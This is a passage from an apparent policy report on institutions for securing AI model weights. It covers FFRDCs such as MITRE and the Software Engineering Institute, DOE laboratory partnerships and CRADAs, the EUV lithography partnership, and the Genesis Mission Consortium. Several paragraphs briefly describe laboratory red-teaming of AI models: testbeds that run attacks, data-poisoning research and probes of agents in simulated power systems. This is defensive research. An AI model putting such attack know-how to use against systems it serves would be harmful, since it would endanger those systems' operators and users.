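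The legal defect is the easiest part to avoid. Congress could authorize a security corporation in one sentence, as it has done for foundations that support health, agricultural and energy research. The same law could set the length of the funding and the grounds for termination, so that a new secretary could not remove them. A later Congress still could, and the bill might take a year or more to pass. Alternatively, AI companies could found the body with their own lawyers and some of their own money, then ask for federal support. The control act is much less likely to apply to a body like that, since its members would have their own reasons to protect their model weights, much as NASA's partner had its own reason to broadcast. Some of the money would also continue after a change of government. SEMATECH carried on after its subsidy ended because its members were already paying half.

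The Office of Legal Counsel also identified a problem that arises however a corporation was created. If an agency keeps significant control over a private corporation that spends public money for it, the control act may apply on that ground alone. If the agency gives up control, it may be handing government power to a private body, which the Constitution limits. The office did not resolve this problem. A security body would be less exposed to it if it did research itself and left an agency to distribute grants.

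Full independence would not suit a security body, because its engineers would need clearances, classified information about attacks and a government team to try to break into their prototypes. The agencies that supply these could withdraw them as easily as money. The sponsor also has good reason to stop work that has become dangerous or useless. The practical aim is to make it slow and difficult to withdraw support for political reasons, but quick to do so for security reasons. The law could, for example, require a year's notice and a published explanation before funding ends, but let the agency suspend access to classified material overnight.

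NIST's present approach gives the agency nearly all the control. A company with a tamper-resistant chip design could apply now, because the open call covers security measurements and standards. However, requiring a financial return would cause problems. If NIST favors proposals that promise to make money, it will tend to fund the security features that customers already want, which companies have the most reason to develop anyway. The government would also own part of one supplier while other agencies tested that supplier's chips against its competitors'. The government's stake in Intel, which came from the factory subsidies, rose in value from $8.9 billion in August 2025 to $44.6 billion the following July. A stake that valuable makes it harder to publish test results that would lower the share price.

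A patent license would suit security research better than the other returns NIST may ask for. The government could let every American chipmaker use a protected design that public money had helped develop, and it would own no shares that could lose value if a rival's design turned out to be better.

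## Federally funded research and development centers

The Commerce Department lost its chip center because it had, in effect, founded a corporation without permission from Congress. An agency that sponsors a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) avoids that problem because it hires an existing university, nonprofit or company to run the center. In *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, a review for Congress, Gallo (2026) counts 41 centers and 12 sponsoring agencies. The centers spent more than $31 billion of federal research money in fiscal year 2024, about 17 percent of the total. The Department of Energy sponsors 16 centers, mostly national laboratories.

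Federally funded research and development centers grew out of the Second World War, when the government needed scientists it could not easily recruit under its own hiring rules. Their main attraction for AI security is that they can have access to both government and company secrets but have no products to sell.

### What the rules allow

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal contracts, defines federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). The Trump administration is rewriting it, and many agencies already use the new text while formal rulemaking continues. The rewritten chapter on research contracts, *FAR Overhaul*, keeps nearly all the old rules on FFRDCs but now forbids centers from using their privileged access to compete with private companies. The older text, *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, states only that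 the government does not intend them to do so. The White House's *OMB Advances Revolutionary FAR Overhaul with Formal Publication of Regulatory Changes* (2026) also proposes a full review of the rules at least every four years, so a center's rules could change within a single five-year agreement.

To set up a center, an agency must check that nobody else can meet the need as well and publish a notice at least 90 days before it signs. It must also notify the White House science office, have enough expertise to judge the center's work, and get approval from the agency's head. The Defense Department cannot currently set up new centers because Congress has banned it from doing so every year since 1993.

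The sponsoring agency and the operator sign an agreement for up to five years. *35.017-1 Sponsoring agreements* requires it to define the center's purpose, settle who owns the assets if the relationship ends, and specify whether the center may work for anyone else. Before each renewal, the agency must review whether it still needs the center, whether someone else could do the work, and whether the center is still objective and efficient. Renewal is common. RAND, for example, has run the Air Force's policy research center since 1946.

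In return for its long relationship with its sponsor, the center must be free of conflicts of interest, disclose its affairs fully to the sponsor and stay out of competitions for ordinary federal contracts. Its parent organization can still bid for other federal work. The center also may not manufacture in quantity unless a law allows it.

### One task, from request to report

In September 2025 the Space Force ordered a year of cybersecurity support from a center that MITRE, a nonprofit, runs for NIST. The order is worth up to $1.93 million and pays for an estimated ten people, according to HigherGov, a database of federal contracts.

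Because NIST sponsors the center, the Space Force had to give NIST documents on competition with private industry and justify buying through another agency. The work also had to fit the center's mission. The government then negotiated directly with MITRE. The database still lists the order as openly competed, apparently because MITRE won the overall contract in an open competition in 2014. MITRE recovers its costs and earns a fixed fee, so a longer job brings it no extra profit, but it also has little reason to keep costs down.

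MITRE must deliver scientific and technical reports on its work. Under a civilian research contract, the government normally gets unlimited rights in the reports, data and software that the contractor first produces for it. MITRE can keep title to its inventions under the usual Bayh-Dole terms. The rules encourage agencies to share results with other agencies and with companies, as far as security and data protection allow. A report on weaknesses in a satellite system would probably go only to the people who need it, while most of the same center's work for NIST is published on a public website.

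### Where vendors build together

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) in Maryland does that public work. NIST hired MITRE in 2014 to support the NCCoE through the National Cybersecurity FFRDC, the first FFRDC NIST had sponsored, with initial tasks worth $29 million. MITRE (2024) announced a renewal that runs through 2029. The FFRDC spent $23.6 million of federal research money in fiscal year 2024, about 1 percent of the total for the six FFRDCs that MITRE operates.

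In January 2026, the cybersecurity center had 22 active projects and formal agreements with more than 180 organizations, according to NCCoE (2026). A vendor that wants to join a technology demonstration signs a CRADA and contributes hardware, software or expertise. Its engineers work with other vendors, including rivals, to connect their products into a complete system that follows NIST's standards. The center's staff then write a guide to building the system, ask for public comments and publish the result for free. Vendors have good reason to take part because federal buyers read the guides, and vendors reveal few secrets because their products are already on sale.

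The largest recent example was a project on zero trust, an approach in which a network checks every request for access instead of trusting anyone already inside. Working with 24 vendors, the center built 19 versions of such a system, and several federal agencies have adopted solutions based on them. NIST chose the first vendors in mid-2021, released early drafts about a year later and published the final guide in June 2025. A project on SL5 data centers that started in early 2027 and kept the same pace would finish in 2031, two or three years after the SL5 Task Force hopes companies will have the option. Companies could work from the drafts, though, and a project with fewer designs should go faster.

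The bigger limitation is that the center builds its demonstrations from commercial technology. That approach would suit a reference design for confidential computing, which several companies sell and customers find hard to set up correctly, but not a tamper-resistant accelerator, because nobody makes one. The center's current AI projects are also only loosely related to protecting model weights against foreign states. They include a profile that applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI, a software platform for testing attacks on machine learning models, and a planned project on verifying the identity of AI agents.

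In a smaller project, the cybersecurity center is working on automating NIST's program for validating cryptographic modules, which can't keep up with the number and complexity of the products vendors submit. If a secure weight module had to wait in the same queue, a company might have a finished device but no official proof that it worked.

### The Software Engineering Institute

The Software Engineering Institute, founded in 1984 and run by Carnegie Mellon University for the Defense Department, is a better precedent for work that begins before there is anything to buy. Carnegie Mellon University's *Renewed Mission* describes it as the only FFRDC that focuses on software engineering, AI and cybersecurity. It mostly produces methods. According to the university, these include a language for describing and analyzing the architecture of complex systems and, more recently, a set of practices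 for engineering AI systems. Since 1988 its CERT Coordination Center has also passed reports of software flaws from the researchers who find them to the vendors who must fix them. That experience would be useful to a body handling flaws in the systems of competing AI companies.

The institute spent $147.4 million of federal research money in fiscal year 2024. Its 2025 contract is worth up to $1.5 billion through June 2030, but ExecutiveGov's *Carnegie Mellon University Books $1.5B Contract for DOD R&D* reports that the Air Force committed only $416,000 at signing. Five years of spending at the 2024 rate would use about half the maximum. The $3.2 billion listed in the award notice on HigherGov (2025) may cover a longer period, since Collins, in *Strategic Services' branch receives contracting unit award for 2025*, describes the renewal as lasting ten years. Both totals limit what agencies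 may order and do not guarantee the institute any particular amount of work.

The Air Force awarded the contract without competition, under a rule that lets agencies preserve an essential research capability. A defense center like this one can also take on classified work, which the public projects at NIST's center cannot include. Formal verification of the software that handles model weights would suit the institute's skills. The institute would still need the companies' code and would have to schedule the work alongside the Defense Department's other requests.

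### Two new AI centers

In December 2025, NIST turned to MITRE again, this time to run two centers, one for AI in manufacturing and one for protecting critical infrastructure from cyberthreats. The second will study how suppliers of water, electricity, internet access and other essential services can keep working when attackers use AI. CyberScoop puts the two centers' combined cost at $20 million, less than the cybersecurity FFRDC spent in 2024.

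NIST wants both centers to develop AI agents and get industry to adopt them, so the infrastructure center focuses mainly on using AI for defense. Companies that need to defend their own models would have to find help elsewhere. But some of the center's work would also help protect AI data centers, which need a great deal of electricity and cooling.

These centers started quickly because NIST could make a new agreement with an organization it had worked with for 11 years. In August 2026, NIST (2026) gave them two projects under the Genesis Mission, the Department of Energy's program to speed up science with AI. Their record is still limited, and a MITRE (2026) newsletter from the same month mostly described planned work. Using an existing operator can save a year of setup, but the operator still has to find staff and do the research.

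### Who can be trusted with rivals' secrets

MITRE describes itself in the newsletter as an "objective, independent trusted third party" between government and industry. The claim is self-interested but has some merit. A chip company that shows an unreleased design to a commercial security firm has to worry that the firm also works for a competitor or wants to sell its own fix. An FFRDC can't sell a competing product, and it loses its reason for existing if companies stop trusting it.

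The Professional Services Council, which represents contractors, disputes that only FFRDCs can offer this. It argues that a 2009 reform of weapons buying led to many private engineering companies without conflicts of interest, though its own members would get the work if agencies agreed. The Defense Business Board, a group of business leaders who advise the Pentagon, concluded in 2016 that for-profit companies could by then do most of the technical work. It still saw sound reasons to use FFRDCs in many cases, including their access to competitors' confidential information. The board's view is more persuasive because business leaders had less reason to defend nonprofits.

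Direct evidence that the centers protect companies' data is harder to find. In 2019, GAO found that the Defense Department's five study centers had conflict-of-interest policies that met the rules. These policies are reassuring, but they don't show whether anyone has misused a company's data. Vendors keep returning to NIST's cybersecurity center, which suggests that they have had few bad experiences there, but they bring products that anyone can buy. An AI company would risk much more by handing over the design of the system that protects its weights.

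Although a center is independent of industry, it must fully disclose its affairs to its government sponsor, so an AI company should assume the sponsor can learn whatever the center learns. If Commerce were the sponsor, the same department would be testing companies' security, enforcing export controls on their technology and holding shares in some chipmakers. An AI company might be happy to show its weaknesses to MITRE but very reluctant to show them to Commerce. The sponsoring agreement would need to limit which officials can see company data and bar the department from using it for enforcement, except where a law requires disclosure.

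### No competition, a wider mission and a ceiling on staff

Critics have complained for decades that FFRDCs do not have to compete for their work. In 1997 another Pentagon advisory body, the Defense Science Board, found that this lack of competition was often unjustified and did not serve the department in the long run. But the Department of Energy found that each contest to run a center took about 18 months of staff time and that a bidder spent $3 million to $5 million. It concluded that the new operators had in most cases done no better than the old ones, though it was judging its own contests and had just moved away from holding them automatically. A change of operator would be especially awkward in AI security, because the new operator would inherit the secrets that companies had entrusted to the old one. It makes more sense to let companies compete for the parts of a project that involve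 no rival's data, such as building test equipment.

The opposite danger is mission creep, in which a center gradually takes on work it was not set up to do. The Space Force order is a mild case, since NIST created the center mainly to help organizations adopt secure commercial technology. Each such task may be useful, but together they can leave a center with shallow expertise in many areas. That lack of depth would be a serious problem for a center that must keep up with the world's best hardware attackers.

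Congress tries to control growth in the defense centers by limiting how much staff time the Defense Department can buy from them each year. Pentagon officials told GAO in 2018 that demand was far above the limit and they had to put off some work. An AI security team at the Software Engineering Institute would therefore compete with weapons programs for hours, even if it had funding. The limit does not cover the centers' work for other agencies, so a civilian agency such as NIST could pay for the team instead.

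Oversight is uneven too. In 2022, GAO found that the Pentagon office overseeing the department's FFRDCs did not get yearly information on their performance. Two years later, it found that the Department of Homeland Security did not fully analyze user feedback on its centers' work. AI companies would notice a bad security test sooner than Congress would, so the sponsor should ask them about the quality of the center's work.

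### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

The most serious weakness of these centers is that a single agency can take away their work. *NoVa govcon firm Mitre to lay off 442 employees after DOGE cuts* (JoJack, 2025) reports that MITRE planned layoffs in Virginia in spring 2025 after the Trump administration announced cuts of more than $28 million to its contracts. Ordinary contractors were also affected, and Nextgov's *Industry layoffs mount as cancelled contracts and DOGE efforts take hold* (2025) lists 13 companies, including MITRE, that planned to cut 2,425 jobs in Virginia and Maryland. In April 2025, the Department of Homeland Security nearly let MITRE's contract for the CVE program expire, extending it only at the last moment. The program assigns the standard identification numbers that security teams worldwide use for software flaws.

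The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that runs FFRDCs, lost work when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut back the Pentagon office that must approve the testing of a weapon before full production can begin. Hegseth called much of the office's work redundant, reduced its civilian staff from 118 to 30 and ended all its contractor support, CBS News reports. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. Even if the savings were real, anyone planning an AI security center should consider how such cuts look to testers, because the center will need a sponsor willing to hear that a favored company's accelerator failed its test.

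Having two sponsors would give a center some protection if one left. The rules allow several agencies to share a center if one takes the lead, and an agency that drops its sponsorship must give the center's other users a chance to take over. MITRE as an organization is fairly safe because it has six centers with different sponsors, but that does not help the engineers at a center whose only sponsor leaves.

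In January 2026 Hegseth ordered a 90-day review of nearly 90 Pentagon laboratories and research centers. According to DefenseScoop's *Data-backed review exposes urgent friction points threatening U.S. defense research enterprise*, the reviewers found no evidence for closing or merging them and instead recommended changes to how money and decisions flow. They also warned that industry now develops AI, cloud computing and microelectronics much faster than the Pentagon can put new technology to use. This applies to AI security, where a test written for one generation of accelerators may be out of date when the next goes on sale.

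### What a center could do for AI security

An FFRDC would be well suited to testing the security of prototype hardware. Staff with clearances could learn from the NSA how a foreign service attacks hardware, try the same methods on a prototype, and tell the manufacturer what failed without revealing which agency first saw the method or where. They could repeat the test for every manufacturer. Their access to classified information would let them imitate the most capable state attackers more closely than commercial teams can.

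The same team could turn its findings into open specifications. Chip designers need to know how long a casing must withstand attack by a state's laboratory, and with which tools. Companies are more likely to accept such a requirement from a center that has tested all their products than from a competitor. The center could also collect reliability data from rival companies and publish only the totals, much as SEMATECH did with its blind comparisons.

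The quickest way to start would be to assign the work to an existing center, under a sponsor that can share classified information. NIST could commission the open specifications from MITRE, and the Defense Department could commission the classified tests from one of its own centers. This split would avoid the ban on new defense centers, but someone would need authority over both halves, or the open specifications would lag behind what the testers know.

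A center could build a prototype of a protected accelerator, but the ban on quantity production means that Nvidia, Google or another company would have to design the commercial version and decide that it was worth selling. A center also could not make companies adopt its specifications, which would take a regulator, a large government order or pressure from customers.

Staffing would be the hardest part. FFRDCs can pay more than the civil service, which is one reason they exist, but the Space Force order works out at about $193,000 per person for the year, which has to cover overhead and MITRE's fee as well as salaries. A team of 50 would cost less than $10 million a year at that rate, but the rate would probably not attract enough people who can take apart an advanced accelerator or who know how a frontier AI company trains its models. Federal law also caps the government's reimbursement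 of a contractor employee's pay at well under $1 million a year, while AI companies have offered their most wanted researchers many times that.

A center could still recruit specialists who care about the mission, want access to classified work, or would rather publish test methods than build products. It could also borrow engineers from AI companies, as SEMATECH did from chipmakers. These engineers could help write open specifications, but they could not test a rival company's prototype without seeing the secrets the center had promised to protect.

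## Department of Energy laboratories as research partners for industry

The Department of Energy (DOE) already has many of the specialists that a new AI security center would struggle to hire. Its 17 national laboratories have more than 87,000 employees, according to a presentation by Antoun (2026), a program manager at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Sixteen of the laboratories are FFRDCs, but unlike MITRE's centers, they work on government-owned sites. In the 1990s, three of them worked with Intel and other chipmakers on an early version of the machines that now print the most advanced AI chips.

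### Government sites, private managers

At a government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) laboratory, the agency owns the site, pays for the work and sets policy, while a contractor hires the staff and manages the research. *Cooperative Research and Development Agreements and Semiconductor Technology* (Schacht and McLoughlin, 1998), a report for Congress, traces this arrangement to the Manhattan Project. The government was in a hurry to build the first atomic bombs, so it paid for the buildings and brought in universities and companies that already knew how to run large organizations.

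A company formed by the University of California, Bechtel, BWXT and Amentum operates Livermore. The laboratory has about 9,340 employees and a budget of about $3.7 billion a year, more than 150 times what MITRE's cybersecurity center spends on federal research. DOE can replace a laboratory's operator while most of the staff and equipment stay. That makes a laboratory much harder to close than Natcast was, though a new energy secretary can still redirect its work.

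Sandia, which has sites in New Mexico and California, is probably the most useful laboratory for SL5. Its engineers design the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons, including locks that should stop a thief from detonating one. A secure weight module poses a similar problem because it must protect its contents from someone who has stolen it and has time to take it apart. Sandia also works on custom chips that withstand radiation, and gained access to commercial chipmaking equipment through its work with SEMATECH's suppliers.

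DOE laboratories can handle secrets at every level, because the department runs separate systems for open, sensitive and classified work. Seven of the laboratories have AI testbeds, which are experimental computers for testing new hardware and software, and DOE staff already use them to red-team AI models. Antoun also lists an Nvidia system at Los Alamos National Laboratory that hosts OpenAI models for classified work, so at least one leading AI company has already trusted a weapons laboratory with its models.

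DOE can also influence chip designers because it buys so many chips. Two of its fastest supercomputers, Frontier at Oak Ridge and El Capitan at Livermore, use AMD processors, and the department has for decades helped AMD design new processor features. AMD would probably take a request for tamper resistance more seriously from DOE than from a research center that buys no chips.

The hardware engineers an AI company would want at Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia are already needed for nuclear weapons programs, which are those laboratories' main mission. The law forbids joint projects with industry that interfere with a laboratory's missions.

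### Three ways for a company to get work done

Suppose a company has built a prototype casing for a secure weight module and wants Sandia to try to break into it. Companies usually work with the laboratories in one of three ways:

| | User facility | Strategic Partnership Project | CRADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company gets | Time on a large instrument or computer | Work by laboratory staff that the company has ordered | Joint research by laboratory and company staff |
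| Who pays | The laboratory if the company publishes its results; the company if it keeps them secret | The company, in full | The company, the laboratory or both, but the laboratory cannot pay the company |
| Who decides | Scientists who review the proposals | The laboratory, with DOE's approval | The laboratory, with DOE's approval |

A user facility would not help much, because the company needs Sandia's red team more than its instruments. A Strategic Partnership Project would suit a single test, but the sponsor must reimburse the full cost under the federal rules in CustomsMobile's *Terms governing Strategic Partnership Projects*. The laboratory also cannot sign until DOE approves, according to a regulation reproduced on FindLaw.

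A CRADA would be better if the company wanted to redesign the casing with Sandia's engineers. An earlier version of DOE's rules required a partner to contribute more than money or equipment (DOE, 2016). The laboratory's partnerships office negotiates the terms and checks them against export controls. At Berkeley Lab, the office must also give other companies a fair chance to hear about such opportunities. It then sends DOE a joint work statement and the agreement.

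The company usually has to pay in advance. A standard agreement from the National Energy Technology Laboratory (NETL, 2026), the only Department of Energy laboratory run by federal employees, requires a partner to pay its share for the first billing period before work starts, plus another 60 days of funding. This requirement would matter little to Google but could be a serious obstacle for a startup.

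In the 1980s, DOE headquarters took up to two years to decide whether to approve some agreements. Congress authorized CRADAs at contractor-operated laboratories in 1989, but the department then spent more than a year writing rules and changing the operators' contracts. GAO's *Technology Transfer* reported to Congress in 1993 that DOE's tight central control was holding its laboratories back, while the Army and NIST managed with little headquarters involvement. By 1998, DOE had 90 days to review a joint work statement, or 30 for a small business, on top of the usual 30 days for the agreement itself.

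Sandia has since tested a shortcut for low-risk projects. DOE approves a master scope of work that describes a type of project, and the laboratory can use that approval for later agreements of the same type. R&D World reports that Sandia completed 78 percent of these agreements in 30 days or less. Sandia also signed about twice as many CRADAs in 2024 as in an average year in the early 2000s. A new CRADA order from DOE (2026), issued in August, keeps the shortcut.

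Trying to break into a casing with the methods of a foreign intelligence service is unlikely to count as low risk. DOE's new order on paid work, *Non-Federal Strategic Partnership Projects* (2026), sets oversight in proportion to risk and still requires the department to review projects with "elevated risk factors." The company should therefore plan for months of negotiation before the first test. Once that test has shown what the work involves, the company could save time by asking DOE to approve a master scope for the whole series.

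DOE can also use other transaction agreements, for example to pay a chip company to change its design. However, EFI Foundation's *Untapped Benefits of DOE's Other Transaction Authority* (2026) finds that DOE has rarely used these agreements unless Congress asked for them in a specific program.

DOE has not had good data on how well its partnerships work. GAO concluded in 2009 that the department could not judge how effectively its laboratories transferred technology to industry because it had neither overall goals nor reliable figures. The DOE Office of Inspector General (2018) found that laboratories mostly followed the rules for approving and funding CRADAs but had problems managing the final technical reports, which other companies and agencies depend on to learn what a project discovered.

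### Chipmakers take over a laboratory program

The largest of these partnerships developed extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. Chip factories print circuits with light, and light with a shorter wavelength can print finer lines. Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so EUV machines need a vacuum and nearly perfect mirrors instead of lenses.

In 1986, researchers at AT&T's Bell Labs proposed an early version of extreme ultraviolet lithography to the government. Reviewers harshly rejected the proposal and predicted that chips would never need lines as thin as 0.1 microns, according to *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024), a history from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Two years later, scientists from Livermore's laser fusion program proposed a complete system, and in the early 1990s Sandia and Bell Labs demonstrated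 one that used a laser to produce the light. DOE began funding a national program in 1994 but ended it a few years later as its budget shrank.

Intel paid to keep the research team together and then formed a company, EUV LLC, with Motorola and AMD. In March 1997, EUV LLC signed a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with Livermore, Sandia and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The chipmakers promised $250 million over three years, which covered all of the laboratories' costs. Energy Secretary Federico Peña announced the deal that September as the largest CRADA in the department's history. *Industry funds DOE lithography development* (Semiconductor Digest, 1997) reported that other American companies could join for at least $5 million.

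DOE agreed partly because the money kept a skilled team at work and better chips would help it simulate nuclear explosions if a treaty banned real tests. Peter Dunn, the editor of the trade newsletter WaferNews, wrote that the department was also "paying the light bills" and showing that companies would pay for its laboratories' work (Dunn, in *The EUV-LLC and the systems integration question*).

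The three laboratories worked as a "virtual national laboratory" under a single management, so the companies did not have to negotiate with each separately. Sandia provided the light source and the light-sensitive coating for the chips, and assembled the machine. Livermore made the mirror coatings and the blanks for the masks, which carry the circuit pattern. Berkeley, which received about 10 percent of the money, measured the mirrors' accuracy, according to Bashor (1997) in Berkeley's *"Superchips" Partnership Teams Intel and Three National Labs*.

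In 1997, a SEMATECH task force ranked EUV fourth among the possible successors to existing lithography, and few people in the industry expected it to work. But Sandia National Laboratories' *Decades of innovation* reports that the laboratories built a working 10-foot-tall, 10-ton prototype within four years, and that the whole program cost $300 million. Micron, IBM and the German chipmaker Infineon joined later. Sandia Lab News reported that an extension of the agreement would let members use the prototype to test their own masks and coatings before toolmakers had a machine to sell.

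### Who would build the machine

EUV LLC received the rights to all the EUV patents and other intellectual property from the partnership. DOE kept the right to use the technology for defense without paying royalties. But the public had already paid for years of research at the laboratories, and American toolmakers worried that the chipmakers would hand the results to a foreign company.

At the time, the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon had 50 and 29 percent of the world market for these machines. The Dutch company ASML had 10 percent, and all the American companies together had less. EUV LLC was negotiating licenses with several toolmakers, including Nikon. Art Zafiropoulo, the president of the American toolmaker Ultratech, warned that choosing a foreign company could destroy the American lithography business. He proposed a separate American group that would build a prototype and then raise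 money on the stock market. Dunn thought the chipmakers would take good machines from "the US, Japan, or Mars" if they arrived on time.

Supporters of the deal replied that the chipmakers were paying for the work and could choose their suppliers. Schacht and McLoughlin point out that the law requires laboratories to prefer partners that will manufacture in the United States but does not exclude foreign companies. DOE had also written a "net U.S. benefit" requirement into the agreement. Peña said that any foreign licensee would have to build its machines in the United States for the first two years.

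The government stopped EUV LLC from licensing its technology to the Japanese toolmakers but accepted ASML, which joined in June 1999. Some officials objected that taxpayer-funded technology would go abroad. To gain admission, ASML promised to build an American factory comparable to its Dutch one, buy 55 percent of the parts for its EUV machines from American suppliers, and share what it had learned in a European research program. Infineon joined by offering $10 million, although the Commerce Department objected.

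Two years later, ASML bought SVG Lithography, which VerWey describes as the last American supplier of lithography tools. After a national security review, the government approved the sale but required ASML to sell Tinsley, SVG's optics business.

Nikon and Canon tried to develop EUV machines without the American research. Canon gave up by 2009 and Nikon in 2011, which left ASML as the only supplier. The former head of EUV LLC later wrote that the ban on Japanese licensees had prevented "a robust competitive environment". The ban probably contributed, but both companies had also spent heavily on rival technologies that failed.

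### From prototype to product

EUV LLC closed in 2004, the year it had hoped a machine would be ready for factories. Engineers had found ways to print finer lines with the older technology, so chipmakers could wait for EUV. ASML shipped two prototypes in 2006 and its first production machine in 2013. Samsung and TSMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker, sold the first chips made with EUV in 2019, 22 years after the CRADA. They did so before Intel, which had paid the most for the early research.

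The laboratory stage cost much less than what followed. In 2012, Intel, Samsung and TSMC together committed $6 billion to ASML to finish the work, 24 times the original $250 million. DARPA also estimated that it had spent $1 billion on advanced lithography by 2005.

*National Technology Policy in Global Markets* (2000), an academic study of the partnership, praised its design and management as an improvement on earlier CRADAs but found that it had trouble reconciling political and economic goals. Later history supports both points. The laboratories continued work on a neglected idea and showed that it worked. American chip designers such as Nvidia now depend on the technology, and American companies still supply many of the parts.

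The United States no longer has a company that makes the complete EUV lithography machine, which costs about $350 million. DOE's free license for defense use is worth much less than it looks, since the government would still need someone to build the machine. I-Connect007 describes a CRADA in which ASML came back to Livermore for help simulating the plasma that produces the light. NIST's proposed investment in xLight is partly an attempt to regain some of this business.

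### What the laboratories test today

None of the laboratories' three best-known AI security projects deals mainly with the theft of model weights. The oldest is the Center for Artificial Intelligence Security Research, which Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee founded in 2023 with the Air Force Research Laboratory and the Department of Homeland Security as partners. According to the laboratory's *ORNL launches Center for AI Security Research*, the center began with AI for cybersecurity, biometrics, satellite image analysis and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Its results should help federal agencies decide whether they can rely on an AI tool.

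The center studies how attackers corrupt training data or cause a model to misread its input, as when a few pieces of tape on a stop sign cause a self-driving car to misread the sign. Its tool Photon uses Oak Ridge's supercomputers to probe models on a very large scale, and Lantern lets researchers test attacks interactively. The center also tests AI systems that defend networks, on a range where staff can simulate malware, and works on AI for drones. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Securing the Future of Artificial Intelligence* describes the part of the center's work closest to protecting model weights, which is assessments that cover hardware, supply chains and the people around a model.

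Livermore's projects serve the energy industry. In April 2026, the laboratory and DOE's energy cybersecurity office launched Mjölnir, a testbed for AI models that help plan and run the power grid. Utilities and technology vendors can upload a model and run attacks against it. According to DOE's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026), the results show how likely the model is to behave unsafely or reveal private data, and how it performs when something fails. A utility can use them to compare several models before buying one.

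Mjölnir does not test whether a thief could copy a model from the computer that stores it. Its closest test measures how much private information an attacker can extract. FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations* mentions that Chinese competitors have tried to find out how Anthropic's models work, but Mjölnir's users are utilities and their suppliers. A leading AI company would hesitate to upload its best model to someone else's platform because that would create another copy to protect.

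Stormbreaker, which followed in July, tests large language models and AI agents in simulated power systems and the industrial control systems that run them. DOE's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) explains that users can change one thing at a time, such as the instructions, the tools or the environment, and measure the effect. They can also make a task steadily harder until the model fails. The results can show utilities and grid operators how well an AI agent would defend or attack a power system. They could also help AI data center operators, whose facilities need similar control systems for power and cooling.

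The laboratories have gained experience attacking models and working with outside users through these projects. To protect model weights, they would need to combine that experience with Sandia's knowledge of hardware and the help of engineers who know how AI companies store and move their models.

### Using the laboratories to protect weights

The laboratories are better equipped to protect secrets than any new institution would be at the start. They already have guards, cleared staff and classified computers, and DOE's CRADA order requires staff to protect information that a company marks as proprietary. AI companies may also find DOE easier to trust than Commerce, which has an enforcement role. The citizenship rule for clearances would still keep many of a company's engineers out of the classified parts of the project.

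The pace of the work is a bigger problem than the contract. A new generation of AI accelerators comes out every year or two, while the EUV prototype took about four years. If Sandia started on a complete secure weight module in 2027 and took as long, the accelerator inside would be several generations old by the time the module worked. The laboratory should therefore concentrate on parts that change slowly, such as the casing, the sensors that detect tampering and the methods for testing both. A chip company could then fit its newest processor into a design that Sandia had already tried to break into.

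Even then, a company would have to turn the result into something it could sell. EPTA's *Department of Energy* (2021), a summary of a GAO review, cites a 2015 commission that identified the cost of collaboration and the immaturity of laboratory technology as barriers. EUV overcame these barriers because Intel and two competitors were willing to invest billions in a supplier. AI companies could similarly promise to buy a protected accelerator, but they would have to commit much sooner than Intel did.

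EUV's patent terms would be a bad model for AI security research. The chipmakers paid for all of the EUV research and got the rights, which was reasonable because they wanted a supplier to sell the tool widely. The government has an interest in protecting every American company with valuable model weights, including those too small to join a research partnership. If a few AI companies paid the full cost of developing a secure module, they could reasonably ask for the same terms and keep competitors out. DOE would have a better chance of getting a license for everyone if it paid part of the cost and settled the license before work began.

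The manufacturer's nationality matters more for a security module than it did for lithography, because a foreign supplier of security hardware could plant a backdoor as well as raise its prices or stop deliveries, as a foreign toolmaker can. Yet if DOE excluded every foreign company, it might end up with one supplier again. A safer plan would be to license at least two manufacturers, allow companies from allied countries to apply, and have Sandia take apart samples from each manufacturer.

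Sandia should not depend on those manufacturers to fund this work. Buyers of a security module would have to trust the laboratory's verdict, and a laboratory that depended on the maker's fees would have a reason to be lenient. DOE could let companies pay for development under a CRADA but pay for the attack tests itself.

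## The Genesis Mission Consortium, which brings AI companies to the laboratories

The Department of Energy has brought the leading AI companies to its laboratories through the Genesis Mission, its program to speed up science with AI. President Trump started the program on November 24, 2025, with the executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025). The department hopes it will double the productivity of American research within ten years. Companies take part mainly through the Genesis Mission Consortium, which also includes all 17 national laboratories. The consortium is the largest current arrangement of its kind, but it seems to do very little joint research on protecting model weights.

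### What the order set up

Under the order, the energy secretary must build the American Science and Security Platform, a shared system that gives researchers access to the laboratories' supercomputers, cloud computing, AI models and the government's scientific data. The president's science adviser leads the overall mission and coordinates the other agencies. The secretary also keeps a list of national challenges in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors, and must review it every year.

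The secretary had 270 days to try to show a first version of the platform working on at least one challenge. The department demonstrated the platform on July 22, 2026, a month before the deadline, although FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) mentions several earlier delays.

The order provided no money, and most of the work depends on what Congress appropriates. Nobody can enforce the order in court, and a later president could revoke it.

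### How companies join

In December 2025 the department signed memorandums of understanding with 24 organizations, including AMD, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. According to insideHPC's *Genesis Mission* (2025), each organization either had answered a request for information or already had related projects with the department. The consortium opened on February 9, 2026, eleven weeks after the order.

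TechWerx, which is operated by the nonprofit research institute RTI International, administers the consortium. It is a partnership intermediary, an outside body that helps a federal agency find and manage partners. RTI's *Accelerating AI-Enabled Discovery to Deliver Real-World Impact* lists TechWerx's duties, which include handling agreements and subawards and organizing events and working groups. RTI existed long before the mission, so the department did not have to found a corporation, the step that led to Natcast's failure. Using an existing operator probably also explains much of the speed with which the consortium formed.

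Joining the consortium appears informal. The Department of Energy invites interested organizations to send an email and subscribe to updates, and its collaboration page mentions no fee or admission test. In July the Department of Energy (2026) counted 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropies among the members, along with the laboratories and five nuclear weapons plants and sites. It was starting to bring in universities at the time.

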